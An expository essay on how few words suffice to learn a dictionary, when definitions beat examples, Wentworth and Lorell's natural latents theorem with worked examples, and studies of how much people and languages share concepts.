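In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues (2014) worked out how few words a reader would need to know to learn the rest of a dictionary from its definitions. They represented each dictionary as a network, with an arrow from every word used in a definition to the word being defined. A starting vocabulary is sufficient if the reader can learn all the other words, one at a time, from definitions that contain only words they already know.

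A reader gets stuck when the unknown words form a loop. If the dictionary defines "big" by "small" and "small" by "big", someone who knows neither word can't learn either, but someone who knows one can learn the other. A starting vocabulary is enough to learn the rest of the dictionary exactly when it includes at least one word from every loop. This is because when a reader is stuck, every word they don't know has another unknown word in its definition. If they keep looking up these unknown words, they must eventually return to one they have already looked up, because the dictionary is finite, and so complete a loop that contains no word they know.

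The researchers first removed every word that no definition uses, since knowing such a word doesn't help a reader understand any other. They repeated this with the remaining words until none were left to remove. In a toy dictionary from their earlier paper, *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), "apple", "banana" and "tomato" go first, followed by "color" and "eatable". The remaining words, called the kernel, are enough to define all the others.

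The researchers then looked for the smallest sufficient vocabulary within the kernel. No known method does this quickly for every possible network, so they treated it as an optimisation problem, in which a program had to choose as few words as possible while including at least one from each loop. There were too many loops to list in advance, so the researchers added loops to the problem as needed. The program found the smallest vocabularies for two small dictionaries. For two larger ones, it found vocabularies close to the smallest after several days of computation.

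| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest vocabulary found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 (nearly smallest) |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 (nearly smallest) |

These vocabularies contain only about 1.3% to 1.5% of the words. Lexicographers wrote the Cambridge and Longman dictionaries for people with limited English and meant to define every word using about 2,000 common ones. The researchers found that the dictionaries didn't strictly follow this rule, but that a much smaller vocabulary would have been enough.

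Each dictionary has a huge number of different smallest vocabularies, just as a reader could start with either "big" or "small", so the results don't identify one set of basic words that all the others depend on. Most of the kernel's words belong to a tightly connected core, and these are about as concrete on average as words outside the kernel, so the kernel doesn't consist mainly of names for things one can point to. People tend to learn core words earlier and use them more often, but the differences are modest. The difference in learning age shrinks considerably once the researchers allow for how common the words are.

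The analysis used only the first meaning of each word and ignored word order, so "glee at another's misfortune" and "misfortune at another's glee" would count as the same definition. It also assumed that anyone who knows the words in a definition can learn the word it defines. Someone could know every word in "feathered flying thing" and still not know that penguins are birds. But readers can sometimes guess an unknown word from the rest of a definition, which would let them start with fewer words. The figure of 373 is therefore a better measure of the loops in a dictionary than of what a person needs to know. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues expect people to keep learning words from both experience and definitions throughout their lives.

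### Examples or definitions

Wentworth advises writers to leave definitions out of nonmathematical work and give a few examples instead. This makes sense when readers already have the category, since a few examples may be enough to show which one the writer means. Some words can't be taught without examples. People have to see ochre to know what colour it is, however it is defined.

A definition works better than examples when the reader knows the concepts in it but hasn't seen them combined. "Glee at another's misfortune" explains "Schadenfreude" in four words, while a reader might take a story about someone laughing at a rival's fall as an example of cruelty or rivalry. Examples can also suggest too narrow a category, as the three Dalmatians did in Xu and Tenenbaum's experiments.

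A definition can also help when the members of a category don't look alike. In *On Learning Natural-Science Categories That Violate the Family-Resemblance Principle*, Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues found that igneous, metamorphic and sedimentary rocks don't form neat clusters by similarity. A few samples of igneous rock would therefore give a poor idea of the whole category. The definition "rock that solidified from molten material" covers the whole category, but it isn't enough to let a beginner recognise an igneous rock.

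Moskvichev, Tikhonov and Steyvers (2019), in *A Picture is Worth 7.17 Words*, directly compared the two ways of teaching. People recruited online learned to sort drawings of fish into two types by one or two features, such as the fin or tail. They then prepared three lessons for other people, one with only words, one with only pictures, and one with both. The researchers analysed lessons from 101 teachers who had learned the rule well and followed the instructions. The word-only lessons averaged 34.86 words and the picture-only lessons 4.86 pictures, which gives the ratio in the title.

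The teachers wrote longer explanations when the two types of fish looked very similar, probably because small visual differences are hard to put into words. They used more pictures when the fish varied in more ways. A picture shows every feature of a fish, including the irrelevant ones, so students need several to tell which feature matters. The researchers didn't find that similarity affected the number of pictures, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule it out. They also couldn't compare in detail how well the lessons worked, because the students' median accuracy was 93%, which left too little variation.

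A later study, *Sharing visual teaching categories through language* (Moskvichev and others, 2023), gives a better test of how well people learn. In it, words and examples worked equally well when teachers could use as much of either as they wanted, and using both worked best. When teachers could use only a little material, words were more reliable. This is evidence against replacing definitions with a few examples, at least for categories that follow a simple rule.

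But the students in these experiments saw pictures, while an example in an essay is usually another word. A writer who explains "bird" by listing robins, eagles and penguins relies on readers already knowing those words. So the experiments don't directly test Wentworth's advice about writing.

The advice is least useful when people need to agree about borderline cases. A landlord who bans big dogs and gives Great Danes as an example hasn't told the owner of a 21-kilogram dog whether it can stay. The landlord could settle this by defining a big dog as any dog over 25 kilograms, even though nothing about dogs makes 25 kilograms the right cutoff.

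## When two people's categories must match

A definition succeeds if it leads the listener to a category that matches the speaker's. Two people can make exactly the same predictions about the world and still divide it into different categories, so it isn't obvious when their categories will match.

Imagine an island with two kinds of animal. The birds have feathers and lay eggs, and the mammals have fur and bear live young. Each animal is brown or white and has one or two young at a time. All eight combinations of kind, colour and number of young are equally common.

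Alice sorts these animals into birds and mammals. Bob sorts them into brown birds, white birds, brown mammals and white mammals, and has no category for birds in general. Carol ignores colour but counts the young, so her categories include birds with one egg and birds with two. All three expect each combination one time in eight, so no observation could show that any of them is wrong. Merging Bob's two bird categories into one and his two mammal categories into another gives Alice's categories, but there is no way to get Bob's categories from Carol's, because hers leave out colour.

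Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, connect this problem with Quine's argument that very different theories can make the same predictions. In the worst case, according to *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024), there might be no faithful way to map one agent's categories onto another's. Wentworth and Lorell looked for conditions that guarantee such a mapping.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

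Their theorem is part of Wentworth's work on the natural abstraction hypothesis. He had begun this work by early 2020, and in 2021 he announced a project to test the hypothesis. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) separates two claims that people often conflate. The universality hypothesis is that many different minds learn similar summaries of the world. The redundant information hypothesis is that these summaries consist of information that many parts of a system carry. Someone could believe that minds converge and still doubt that redundancy explains the convergence.

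The argument for convergence starts from the fact that a mind is much smaller than the world and has to ignore most of it. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but it doesn't need to track each of the cat's hairs, because noise soon swamps any effect they have. An animal with quite different goals would have the same reasons to track the cat's position and ignore its hairs.

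Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate redundancy with one of Wentworth's examples, a rotating gear. Anyone can work out how fast the gear is turning from the average speed of the atoms in any small patch and their distance from the axle, but not how fast a single atom on the other side is moving. Wentworth thinks most information is like the single atom's speed. Things mostly affect their neighbours, and noise degrades the information at each step, so only information that passes from place to place almost perfectly ends up in many places.

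A gas in a sealed box is an extreme case. After enough collisions, anyone who can't follow every particle exactly can best predict a particle's speed from the average energy of the gas. A far more intelligent observer with the same limitation would also have to use energy, or something equivalent to it. The hypothesis is that trees and windows are at least somewhat like energy in this respect. It also covers more than what many philosophers would call natural kinds. Cars, for example, could be natural abstractions in the same way as trees, but philosophers disagree about whether manufactured things can be natural kinds.

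### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about two people, Alice and Bob, who each have a world-model containing two observations, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable, Λ. On the island, X₁ is an animal's coat, including its colour, and X₂ is its young, including how many there are. The latent variable is the category into which a person puts the animal. Wentworth and Lorell use three conditions:

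Agreement: P(X₁, X₂) is the same in Alice's world-model and in Bob's

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Agreement means that Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of coat and young. They can disagree about anything else, such as what the animals eat.

Mediation means that once a person knows an animal's category, its coat provides no further information about its young. Alice's, Bob's and Carol's categories all satisfy this condition. If Alice knows that an animal is a bird, for example, learning that it is white doesn't help her guess how many eggs it lays.

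Redundancy means that either observation alone determines the category, by some rule f₁ for coats and another rule f₂ for young. Alice's categories satisfy it, since either feathers or eggs alone show that an animal is a bird. Bob's don't, because eggs don't reveal an animal's colour, and Carol's don't, because feathers don't reveal the number of eggs. Alice's category is therefore the only natural latent of the three. The temperature of a gas is also a natural latent, at least approximately, because any sizeable part of the gas is enough to measure it and the detailed states of two well-separated parts are independent given the temperature.

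Exact agreement is hard for real people to reach. A commenter on *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* pointed out that two people in the same room see everything from different angles, so before they can agree, they must describe it in terms that don't depend on where they are standing. The commenter suspected that people develop such descriptions largely because they need to communicate. If so, some of the agreement the theorem assumes results from communication.

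Alice and Bob must also divide what they observe in the same way. Suppose they use X₁ to record whether an animal has feathers and lays eggs or has fur and bears live young, and X₂ to record its colour and number of young. X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so they can't infer anything about an animal's kind from X₂. The only natural latent is an empty one, which puts every animal in the same category, so "bird" is no longer a natural latent even though the animals are the same.

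Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate this point with two particles that are always on the same side of a line, so the position of either one shows which side both are on. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by their midpoint and the distance between them, and the distance doesn't show the side. Wentworth's preferred answer is to divide observations by place and time, since he expects different minds to agree about which things are near each other. That works for separate parts of a gas but helps less in deciding which characteristics of an animal to measure.

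### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

The theorem depends on a simpler result. If one latent variable satisfies mediation and another satisfies redundancy, anyone who knows the mediating one can work out the redundant one. Call the mediating variable Λ and the redundant one R. When each variable has a finite number of values, the proof takes four steps:

1. Fix a value of Λ, such as Bob's category "brown bird". By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent.
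2. By redundancy, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal R. Each uses only one of the two observations, so they are independent too.
3. Let p be the probability that R has some particular value r. Since f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, the probability that both are r is p. Since they are independent, it is also p × p.
4. The equation p = p² holds only if p is 0 or 1. With Λ fixed, R therefore has one value with certainty.

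The same steps work for every value of Λ, so Λ determines R. On the island, knowing Bob's category for an animal is always enough to know Alice's.

*Natural Latents: The Math* (2023) explains the result by comparing the mediating variable to a pipe between X₁ and X₂. Any information that both observations contain must have passed through the pipe, so one can also learn it from the mediating variable.

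### Why only natural latents guarantee a translation

Suppose that Alice's categories are a natural latent, so they satisfy redundancy. The theorem assumes that Bob's categories satisfy mediation. By the result above, Bob's category for an animal always determines Alice's. She can be sure of this without knowing anything else about how Bob thinks.

Alice can't get the same guarantee from any other kind of category. Bob might use an animal's coat as his latent variable, as he does on the island, where his four categories correspond to the four possible coats. This choice always satisfies mediation, because someone who already knows the coat learns nothing more about it from the young. To be sure that her categories translate into Bob's, Alice must therefore be able to work them out from the coat alone. Bob might instead have used the young, as Carol does, so Alice must also be able to work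 out her categories from the young alone. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition, and since her categories also satisfy mediation, they are a natural latent.

A category can match someone else's without being natural. If Alice, like Bob, had a separate category for each coat, her categories would match his perfectly, but she would have had no guarantee of that, and her categories would not match Carol's.

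The guarantee also works in only one direction. Bob's categories determine Alice's, but not the reverse, because she doesn't record colour. If both have natural latents over the same observations, each person's latents determine the other's, and their categories match exactly apart from the labels.

Wentworth and Lorell apply the same reasoning to scientific theories. Scientists who want their concepts to survive a change of theory can look for natural latents. If the old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly and the new theory fully explains how they are related, the new theory's latent variables will determine the old concepts.

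### When natural latents exist

An exact natural latent exists only if some fact can be learned with certainty from either observation and accounts for everything the two observations have in common. On the island, this fact is whether the animal is a bird or a mammal.

Real categories have exceptions. The platypus has fur but lays eggs, so on an island with platypuses, coats and eggs would not always predict each other. Suppose that one furred animal in a hundred lays eggs and one feathered animal in a hundred bears live young. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) notes that one percent of noise is enough to rule out an exact natural latent, so none exists in this case.

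The June 2026 post *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* relates this to two older measures of common information. The Gács–Körner measure is how much information two people, each with one of the observations, can both work out with certainty. Wyner's measure is the least information a latent variable needs to satisfy mediation. On the original island both are 1 bit, the choice between bird and mammal. After we add the exceptions, the Gács–Körner measure falls to 0, while Wyner's remains between 0.92 and 1 bit. An exact natural latent requires the two measures to be equal, and in most cases they aren't. For example, if the mass and volume of robins follow ordinary bell curves and are imperfectly correlated, no exact natural latent exists between them.

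The theorem is therefore useful only because an approximate version holds as well. The redundancy error for X₁ is H(R | X₁), the average number of bits of uncertainty about R that remain once somebody knows X₁. The mediation error is the mutual information that remains between X₁ and X₂ once somebody knows Λ. With two observations, the bound is:

H(R | Λ) ≤ mediation error + redundancy error for X₁ + redundancy error for X₂

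On the island with exceptions, suppose Alice calls an animal a bird if it has feathers. The coat still determines her category, and mediation still holds exactly. If she knows only that an animal lays eggs, she has about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about its category. The platypus therefore hardly affects how well her categories match Bob's. Whatever mediating categories Bob has, someone who knows his category for an animal will have at most 0.08 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, compared with 1 bit for someone who knows nothing about the animal.

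An older version of the theory used a weaker redundancy condition, which let a natural latent contain unrelated information. One person's latent for a series of coin flips might be the coin's bias, while another's might be the bias together with the rainfall in Honolulu on some future date. The stricter condition, which requires each observation to determine the latent, excludes the rainfall but is harder to satisfy. Wentworth and Lorell believed they had proved that a latent of the stricter type exists, at least approximately, whenever one of the older type does. They reported in an update to their online post of *Natural Latents* that the proof had a fatal flaw.

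### The coin example

Wentworth and Lorell work out the errors for a coin of unknown bias, where every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. Someone flips the coin 1,000 times and records the median, which is the side that came up more often. Then they do the same with another 1,000 flips.

The two batches are X₁ and X₂. Given the bias, the flips are independent, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. R is the median of the first batch, so the first batch determines it. The second batch almost always does too, because the two medians are usually the same. Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about R.

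We can check this figure with a rough estimate. The medians are likely to differ only when the coin is close to fair. After a thousand flips, we know the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03. Biases within 0.03 of one half make up 6% of the possible biases. Within this range there is up to 1 bit of uncertainty about the median, and outside it almost none, so the average should be about 0.06 bits.

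Wentworth and Lorell's general bound counts the larger redundancy error twice, so knowing the bias leaves at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about the median. Since the first batch determines its own median exactly, we can count the error once and lower the bound to 0.058 bits. A direct estimate of this uncertainty gives about 0.04 bits, so the bound is fairly close.

The batches must be large because two single flips reveal too little about the coin. *Natural Latents: The Math* uses two flips as an example where no good natural latent exists. The errors also grow with the number of observations, so it is better to treat 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 than as 1,000 separate observations.

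The natural latent is the die's underlying bias, which people can estimate from the rolls but not calculate exactly. The exact proportion of sixes in 1,000 rolls is not a natural latent, because the rolls are not independent given that proportion. Someone who knows it and has seen 999 of the rolls can work out whether the last one was a six.

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) applies the same idea to dogs. A random group of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs gives a good estimate of what dogs are generally like. Once we know that, we learn almost nothing more about the dogs in one group by studying those in another. Two people who have each met many different dogs could therefore have learned nearly the same thing about dogs, even if they never met the same one.

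### Testing the theorem on flowers

In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and Lorell tested the idea on a famous set of measurements of about 150 irises. The measurements are the length and width of each flower's petals and sepals, the leaf-like parts beneath the petals. Lorell ran a clustering program on the data twice, with different starting guesses. The two runs stand for Alice and Bob, and each run's clusters are that person's categories.

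The program describes each cluster by a separate bell curve for each measurement, so the model treats the measurements as independent within a cluster and the mediation error is zero. For redundancy, Wentworth and Lorell asked how much information about the cluster the model loses when it ignores one of the four measurements. This condition is weaker than the earlier one, which required each measurement alone to determine the cluster.

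| Measurement ignored | Information lost, first run (bits) | Information lost, second run (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 0.021 | 0.034 |
| Sepal width | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Petal length | 0.048 | 0.031 |
| Petal width | 0.089 | 0.177 |

The losses add up to 0.168 bits for the first run and 0.246 for the second, allowing for rounding. Even with all four measurements, each run leaves 0.099 bits of uncertainty about a flower's cluster, and the bound adds this amount once for each run. Someone who knows the second run's label for a flower should therefore have at most 0.168 + 0.099 + 0.099 = 0.366 bits of uncertainty about the first run's label. In the other direction, the bound is 0.246 + 0.099 + 0.099 = 0.444 bits.

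Knowing one run's label left 0.222 bits of uncertainty about the other's, in both directions. The labels have an entropy of about 1.57 bits, so knowing one label removed about 86% of the uncertainty about the other.

This was an easy test because both runs used the same program, flowers and four measurements, while real people differ in all of these. The program also assumed mediation, but in real irises, long petals may well tend to be wide even within one species. The two runs also made slightly different predictions about new flowers, and Wentworth and Lorell didn't know how to include this difference in the bounds. So the theorem didn't strictly guarantee that the measured uncertainty would be below the bounds, although it was.

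The choice of measurements also matters. The nine dogs described earlier formed different groups depending on the starting guess, and the theorem doesn't prevent this, because weight is only one observation and redundancy requires at least two. If one person sorted irises by their petals and another by their scent, they would have to show that their measurements corresponded before using the theorem to compare their clusters. Wentworth and Lorell accept that this problem recurs at each level, but hope it ends with agreement about which things are near each other in space and time.

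### Teacups, nouns and verbs

A teacup is a better test of that hope because the analysis can start with particles in space and time instead of a list of characteristics. Wentworth and Lorell imagine a simulation that records the position and orientation of each particle in a teacup at every moment. Because the cup is rigid, the simulation could store the same information much more compactly as the cup's geometry (how the particles are arranged relative to one another) and its trajectory (the path of one reference particle).

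They argue that a rigid cup's geometry is a natural latent over time. The cup keeps its shape, so its state at any moment reveals the geometry. If the cup moves around randomly for long enough, its shape is also the only part of its earlier state that still helps predict its later state. Similarly, the cup's trajectory is a natural latent over its particles. Any particle's path reveals how the whole cup moved, and once the trajectory is known, one particle's path adds no information about another's.

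A person who deals with many rigid objects could then sort the objects' geometries into clusters, one of which would be teacups. The person could also sort the objects' trajectories, and one cluster might be free fall. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that nouns for rigid objects refer to clusters of geometries and verbs for their movements refer to clusters of trajectories. If Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the particles, and their clusters are natural latents, both will have categories for teacups and falling.

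They offer this only as a sketch, and it has large gaps. The argument about the trajectory works only if one already knows the geometry. If the room contains several objects, the method gives a single geometry for all of them together. It also reintroduces the problem of choosing characteristics, since somebody has to decide which features of a shape matter when comparing teacups.

Many words don't fit the sketch. Steven Byrnes, commenting on it, pointed out that "behind" implies a viewpoint, "contaminate" implies that somebody dislikes the result, and "climbing the corporate ladder" relies on an analogy. Wentworth agreed about the words that involve values and analogies, but was less convinced about "behind", which he thought might require vision but not a human brain. So even if the theory works for teacups, people may share many other categories only because they are human.

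### When small differences matter

The theorem requires exact agreement about predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that near agreement is not, in general, almost as good.

In the counterexample, a cable carries a million random bits. If the cable works, the output is identical to the input. If it is broken, the output is random and independent of the input. Alice believes the cable works, Bob believes it is broken, and each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰, or one in a quadrillion.

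For Alice, the message is very nearly a natural latent, because she expects to be able to read it at either end. For Bob, the input and output are already almost independent, so an empty latent is enough. Both latents satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, but Alice's contains a million bits of information and Bob's contains none. By a standard measure, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits, which is how much evidence either would need to take the other's view seriously. Predictions that are close by this measure therefore don't always lead to similar natural latents.

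It is odd to call these predictions close, though, because Alice and Bob expect completely different outputs. The post acknowledges this and suggests that another measure of closeness might work better. Comparing the first hundred bits at each end would also settle the question almost completely. People are unlikely to disagree in this way about dogs and birds because they share so much evidence about them. The problem is more serious in subjects where a little evidence can completely change people's conclusions. One commenter gave the example of a single experiment that decides between two theories of brain activity and leads researchers to categorize that activity quite differently.

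Wentworth and Lorell have found partial repairs. In July 2024 they added a bound that applies if both people construct their latents by a particular sampling procedure, but the error increases with the number of variables. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) considers latents that remain natural however much weight one gives to each possibility. Such a latent is natural under each possibility separately. Alice's latent fails this test if the cable is broken, and Bob's fails it if the cable works, so neither would qualify.

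### The criticisms of 2023

When Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed the theory in 2023, its best-known result was the telephone theorem. The theorem concerns information that passes through a long chain of variables, like a message in the children's game of telephone. Wentworth summarised it as showing that, in the long run, the chain either preserves a piece of information perfectly or loses it completely.

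The reviewers wrote out a formal proof of the theorem but objected that it applied only at infinite distances. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but in another galaxy, noise would have wiped out any trace of it. A theorem about the infinite limit therefore can't explain why the speed is a good summary for the person nearby. Later that month, another critic complained that a related theorem required infinitely many variables. Because there are only finitely many windows, that theorem couldn't explain how anyone comes to have a category for them.

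The 2025 paper answers this objection. Its theorem works with two observations and gives a definite bound on the error. The paper also fully proves that a natural latent is the smallest mediator, in the sense that every other mediator determines it. In 2023 the reviewers had found only informal arguments about minimal latents.

The reviewers noted that no theorem showed that minds learn natural abstractions. Wentworth and Lorell give intuitive reasons to expect that they do. A mind with limited capacity should favour the smallest mediator, and a mind that can't rely on any single observation should favour information it can get from several of them. In separate work they argue for convergence based on description length. But the 2025 theorem concerns people who already have natural latents, and doesn't show that anyone will acquire them. It is also compatible with the view of the critic who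 wrote about windows, who expected a great many natural abstractions, with each mind's choice among them depending on its design and training.

That critic also thought the hard question was why the world so often allows short summaries, and that Wentworth's results mostly assumed they exist. Chan, Lang and Jenner similarly objected to Wentworth's claim to have more or less proved that the summaries are small, and he agreed that the claim was too strong. The 2025 paper describes the situations in which natural latents exist, but how common those situations are is an empirical question.

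The reviewers also pointed out that the theory doesn't divide the shared information into separate categories. A gear's speed and temperature might together form one natural latent. The theorem guarantees that Alice and Bob both have this information, but Alice might record the speed and the temperature while Bob records their sum and their difference in some units. Each can calculate the other's numbers, so both have the same natural latent. Yet most people would say only Alice's categories are natural. The natural abstraction hypothesis includes the claim that minds will settle on a nearly discrete set of categories like Alice's, but the theorem doesn't support that claim.

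Finally, a translation can exist without being practical. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob stored a long message scrambled with one of these functions, his version would determine the original message, but nobody could recover the original from it. Chan, Lang and Jenner concluded that a complete theory must consider how minds represent information as well as how much they have. Translation is much easier for a latent with only a few values. To translate between two people's versions of "bird" and "mammal", we only need to see how each of them classifies a few animals.

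### Matching words to latents

Even when Alice's and Bob's categories match, they have to find out which of his words goes with which of hers. With two categories, one example is enough. If both have 10,000 matching categories and a word for each, there are 10,000! ways to pair up the words, so choosing the right pairing takes about 118,000 bits, or roughly 12 bits per word. A short definition can supply that much, as "feathered flying things" did in the earlier calculation.

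Two people must also work out which observations a word concerns. A birdwatcher may use "bird" for everything with feathers, while a runway manager uses it only for birds that fly. The ability to fly is not a natural latent over coats and eggs, because you can't tell from its eggs whether a bird can fly. But it might be one over other observations, such as the size of a bird's wings and how it escapes from predators. Both people could then have the same two natural latents but use the word "bird" for different ones. Wentworth and Lorell leave it to the people communicating to discover which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world.

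The theorem doesn't settle Quine's question about "gavagai" either. Under the theorem, "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" count as the same latent variable because each determines the other. The linguist and the speaker can therefore be sure they agree about when "gavagai" applies, but Quine would say he never doubted that they could agree on this.

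## How far people and machines share categories in practice

A short definition works only if the speaker and the listener have nearly the same category. The theorem on natural latents gives conditions under which this must be true, but it doesn't show that real people meet those conditions. Psychologists can't observe categories directly, so they have to infer them from people's judgements and word use.

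### One noun, several concepts

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, measured how much people in the United States differ over common nouns. They recruited 1,799 people online and gave half of them ten animals, from finch to whale, and the other half ten American politicians. Each person had one target, such as "finch", and saw the other nine in all 36 possible pairs. For each pair, they chose the one more similar to the target, such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. They answered every question twice, and each time they guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

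The repeated questions were meant to detect careless answers, which could be mistaken for differences in meaning. People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so most had a stable view.

The researchers then sorted the people who had the same target into groups with similar answers, and counted each group as one concept. Their method, called a Chinese restaurant process, treats people like diners arriving one at a time. Each diner joins an occupied table, with a probability that increases with the number already there, or starts a new one. This favours few groups, but the method adds another if that explains the answers much better. It also allows for inconsistency by assuming that two members of a group agree about as often as one person agrees with himself.

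With up to 100 people per noun, this gave 5 to 13 concepts for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. A sample of that size would miss rare concepts, so Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have failed to catch. In its basic form, the estimate is:

total = groups found + ((n − 1) ÷ n) × f₁² ÷ 2f₂

Here n is the number of people, f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ is the number with two. If many groups have only one member, there are probably more groups to find. For example, if 100 people form ten groups, of which four have one member and two have two, the estimated total is 10 + 0.99 × 16 ÷ 4, or about 14 groups. Using a refined version of this formula, Marti and colleagues estimated that some nouns have as many as 50 concepts in the population.

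How often two people have different concepts depends on how many people hold each concept, as well as on the number of concepts. If three groups, each with its own concept, contain 50%, 30% and 20% of people, two people chosen at random belong to the same group with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Marti and colleagues estimate that the probability that two people share a concept is between about 14% and 70% for the animals and between 13% and 33% for the politicians. They conclude that most people we meet have a measurably different concept from ours, although this isn't true of the animals at the top of the range.

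The exact number of groups depends on the method. With the settings used and 100 people, one would expect about five groups before looking at any answers. Even if people differ only gradually, such as in how much weight they give to where an animal lives, the method will still divide them into separate groups. It is therefore safer to conclude that people reliably differ than that "finch" has a particular number of meanings.

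People were mostly unaware of the differences. On most questions they guessed that about two thirds of the others would agree with them, even when almost nobody else had given their answer. Their guesses rose only when real agreement was above about 80%.

A second experiment used features instead of similarity. Sixteen people listed adjectives for the animals or the politicians, and 1,000 others said whether each of 105 adjectives applied to two of the animals or politicians. The results were similar, with 6 to 11 concepts for each animal and 6 to 16 for each politician. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and not feathered, but participants were divided over whether seals are graceful. The researchers acknowledge that some participants may have disagreed about what "graceful" means rather than about seals.

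Neither experiment tested which things people apply a noun to. Two people could disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still call exactly the same birds finches. They would differ in part of the word's intension but agree about its extension.

### Word meanings across languages

People who grow up in one country share much of their experience, so comparing speakers of different languages is a harder test of whether people share categories. In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) compared 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages to test two views. The first is that people everywhere have the same basic categories and each language merely labels them, so common words should have close equivalents in every language. The second is that people learn many of their categories along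 with their language, so words should match best between peoples with similar cultures.

The researchers used the Wikipedia articles in each language. A program assigned each word a position in a space where words that people use in similar contexts are close together. To compare the English "beautiful" with the French "beau", they took four steps:

1. Find the 100 English words closest to "beautiful", using only words with known French translations.
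2. Measure how close the translations of those words are to "beau".
3. Calculate the correlation between the English and French similarities.
4. Repeat the process starting from French, and average the two correlations.

The English words closest to "beautiful" are "colourful", "love" and "delicate", with similarities of 0.55, 0.53 and 0.51. Their French translations have similarities to "beau" of only 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20, and their order differs, which lowers the correlation. A correlation of 1 would mean that the similarities followed the same pattern in both languages.

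| Meaning | Average alignment across languages |
|---|---|
| Words for numbers, times and close relatives (best-aligned words) | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| Food | 0.42 |
| Wind | 0.38 |
| Dog | 0.37 |
| Sad | 0.32 |
| Water | 0.28 |
| Move | 0.14 |
| Feather, branch | 0.12 |

Words for natural kinds and concrete objects did not match best, although one might expect them to if the world supplied our categories. Thompson and colleagues found no sign that concrete words matched better than abstract ones.

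A word can get a low score even when two languages share the category. When the researchers compared English with itself, using two different collections of text, the average score was only 0.53. English speakers presumably had the same categories in both, so much of the shortfall must have other causes, and 0.37 for "dog" is fairly high by comparison. The method also measures which words appear near a word rather than what the word applies to. If writers in one language mention feathers mainly in connection with hunting, and writers in another mention them mainly in connection with hats, "feather" will get a low score even though both languages' words apply to exactly the same objects.

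The scores reflect meaning to some extent, since they had a correlation of 0.33 with people's earlier ratings of how similar 201 pairs of Dutch and English words are in meaning. The correlation rose to 0.60 when Thompson and colleagues averaged over 15 subject areas, so the ranking of subject areas is more trustworthy than the score of any one word.

Alignment was also higher between languages whose speakers had similar cultures. The researchers measured cultural similarity using 92 traits other than language, such as how people obtain food and how they marry. The relationship remained after they allowed for geographical distance and the languages' shared history. Culture, distance and history together explained about 36% of the variation in alignment. Random error would not produce this pattern, but people with similar cultures may write about similar things, which would raise the alignment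 scores even if their categories were no more alike.

Youn and others had earlier found no such effect when they compared languages by which meanings share a word, as "seven" and "week" do in Hungarian. Neighbouring languages were no more alike than randomly chosen ones. Thompson and colleagues also found no link with culture when they used a measure of this kind. But that measure explained far less of the variation in the Dutch and English ratings than their own did, so it is probably a poorer guide to whether translations mean the same thing.

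*Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis et al., 2023) compares word meanings using Wikipedia in 35 languages and English-test essays by 38,500 native speakers of those languages. It finds that concrete meanings vary less than abstract ones, which conflicts with other research, but agrees with that research that both kinds vary with cultural distance. Languages differed less in how they arrange words within a subject area than in how they arrange the areas relative to one another.

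Even a very high score wouldn't show that the world determines a category. People invented counting in tens and the twelve-month calendar, yet words for numbers and times match better across languages than "wind" or "water". Once people adopt such a system, it sets how its words are related, and it can spread from one culture to another. Agreement about wind and dogs may also depend on human bodies, since speakers of all 41 languages have similar senses and body sizes.

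### How people communicate despite the differences

Most of the disagreements that Marti and colleagues found would not stop a definition from working. Whether seals are graceful doesn't affect which animals are seals. A speaker can explain "seal" using features that people agree about, such as being slippery and living in the sea. For the same reason, "feathered" would help define birds better than "majestic" would. People were poor at guessing how much others would agree, but their guesses were higher for the animal comparisons that nearly everyone agreed on. Speakers may have a similar sense of which features others agree about, although the experiment on features didn't ask for guesses.

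Other disagreements concern the edge of a cluster. Marti and colleagues cite the linguist William Labov, who found that people draw the line between cups and bowls at different heights and widths. They disagreed more about unusual vessels than typical ones. Someone who asks for a cup will usually get what they wanted, because the speaker and listener both have the dense middle of the cluster in mind.

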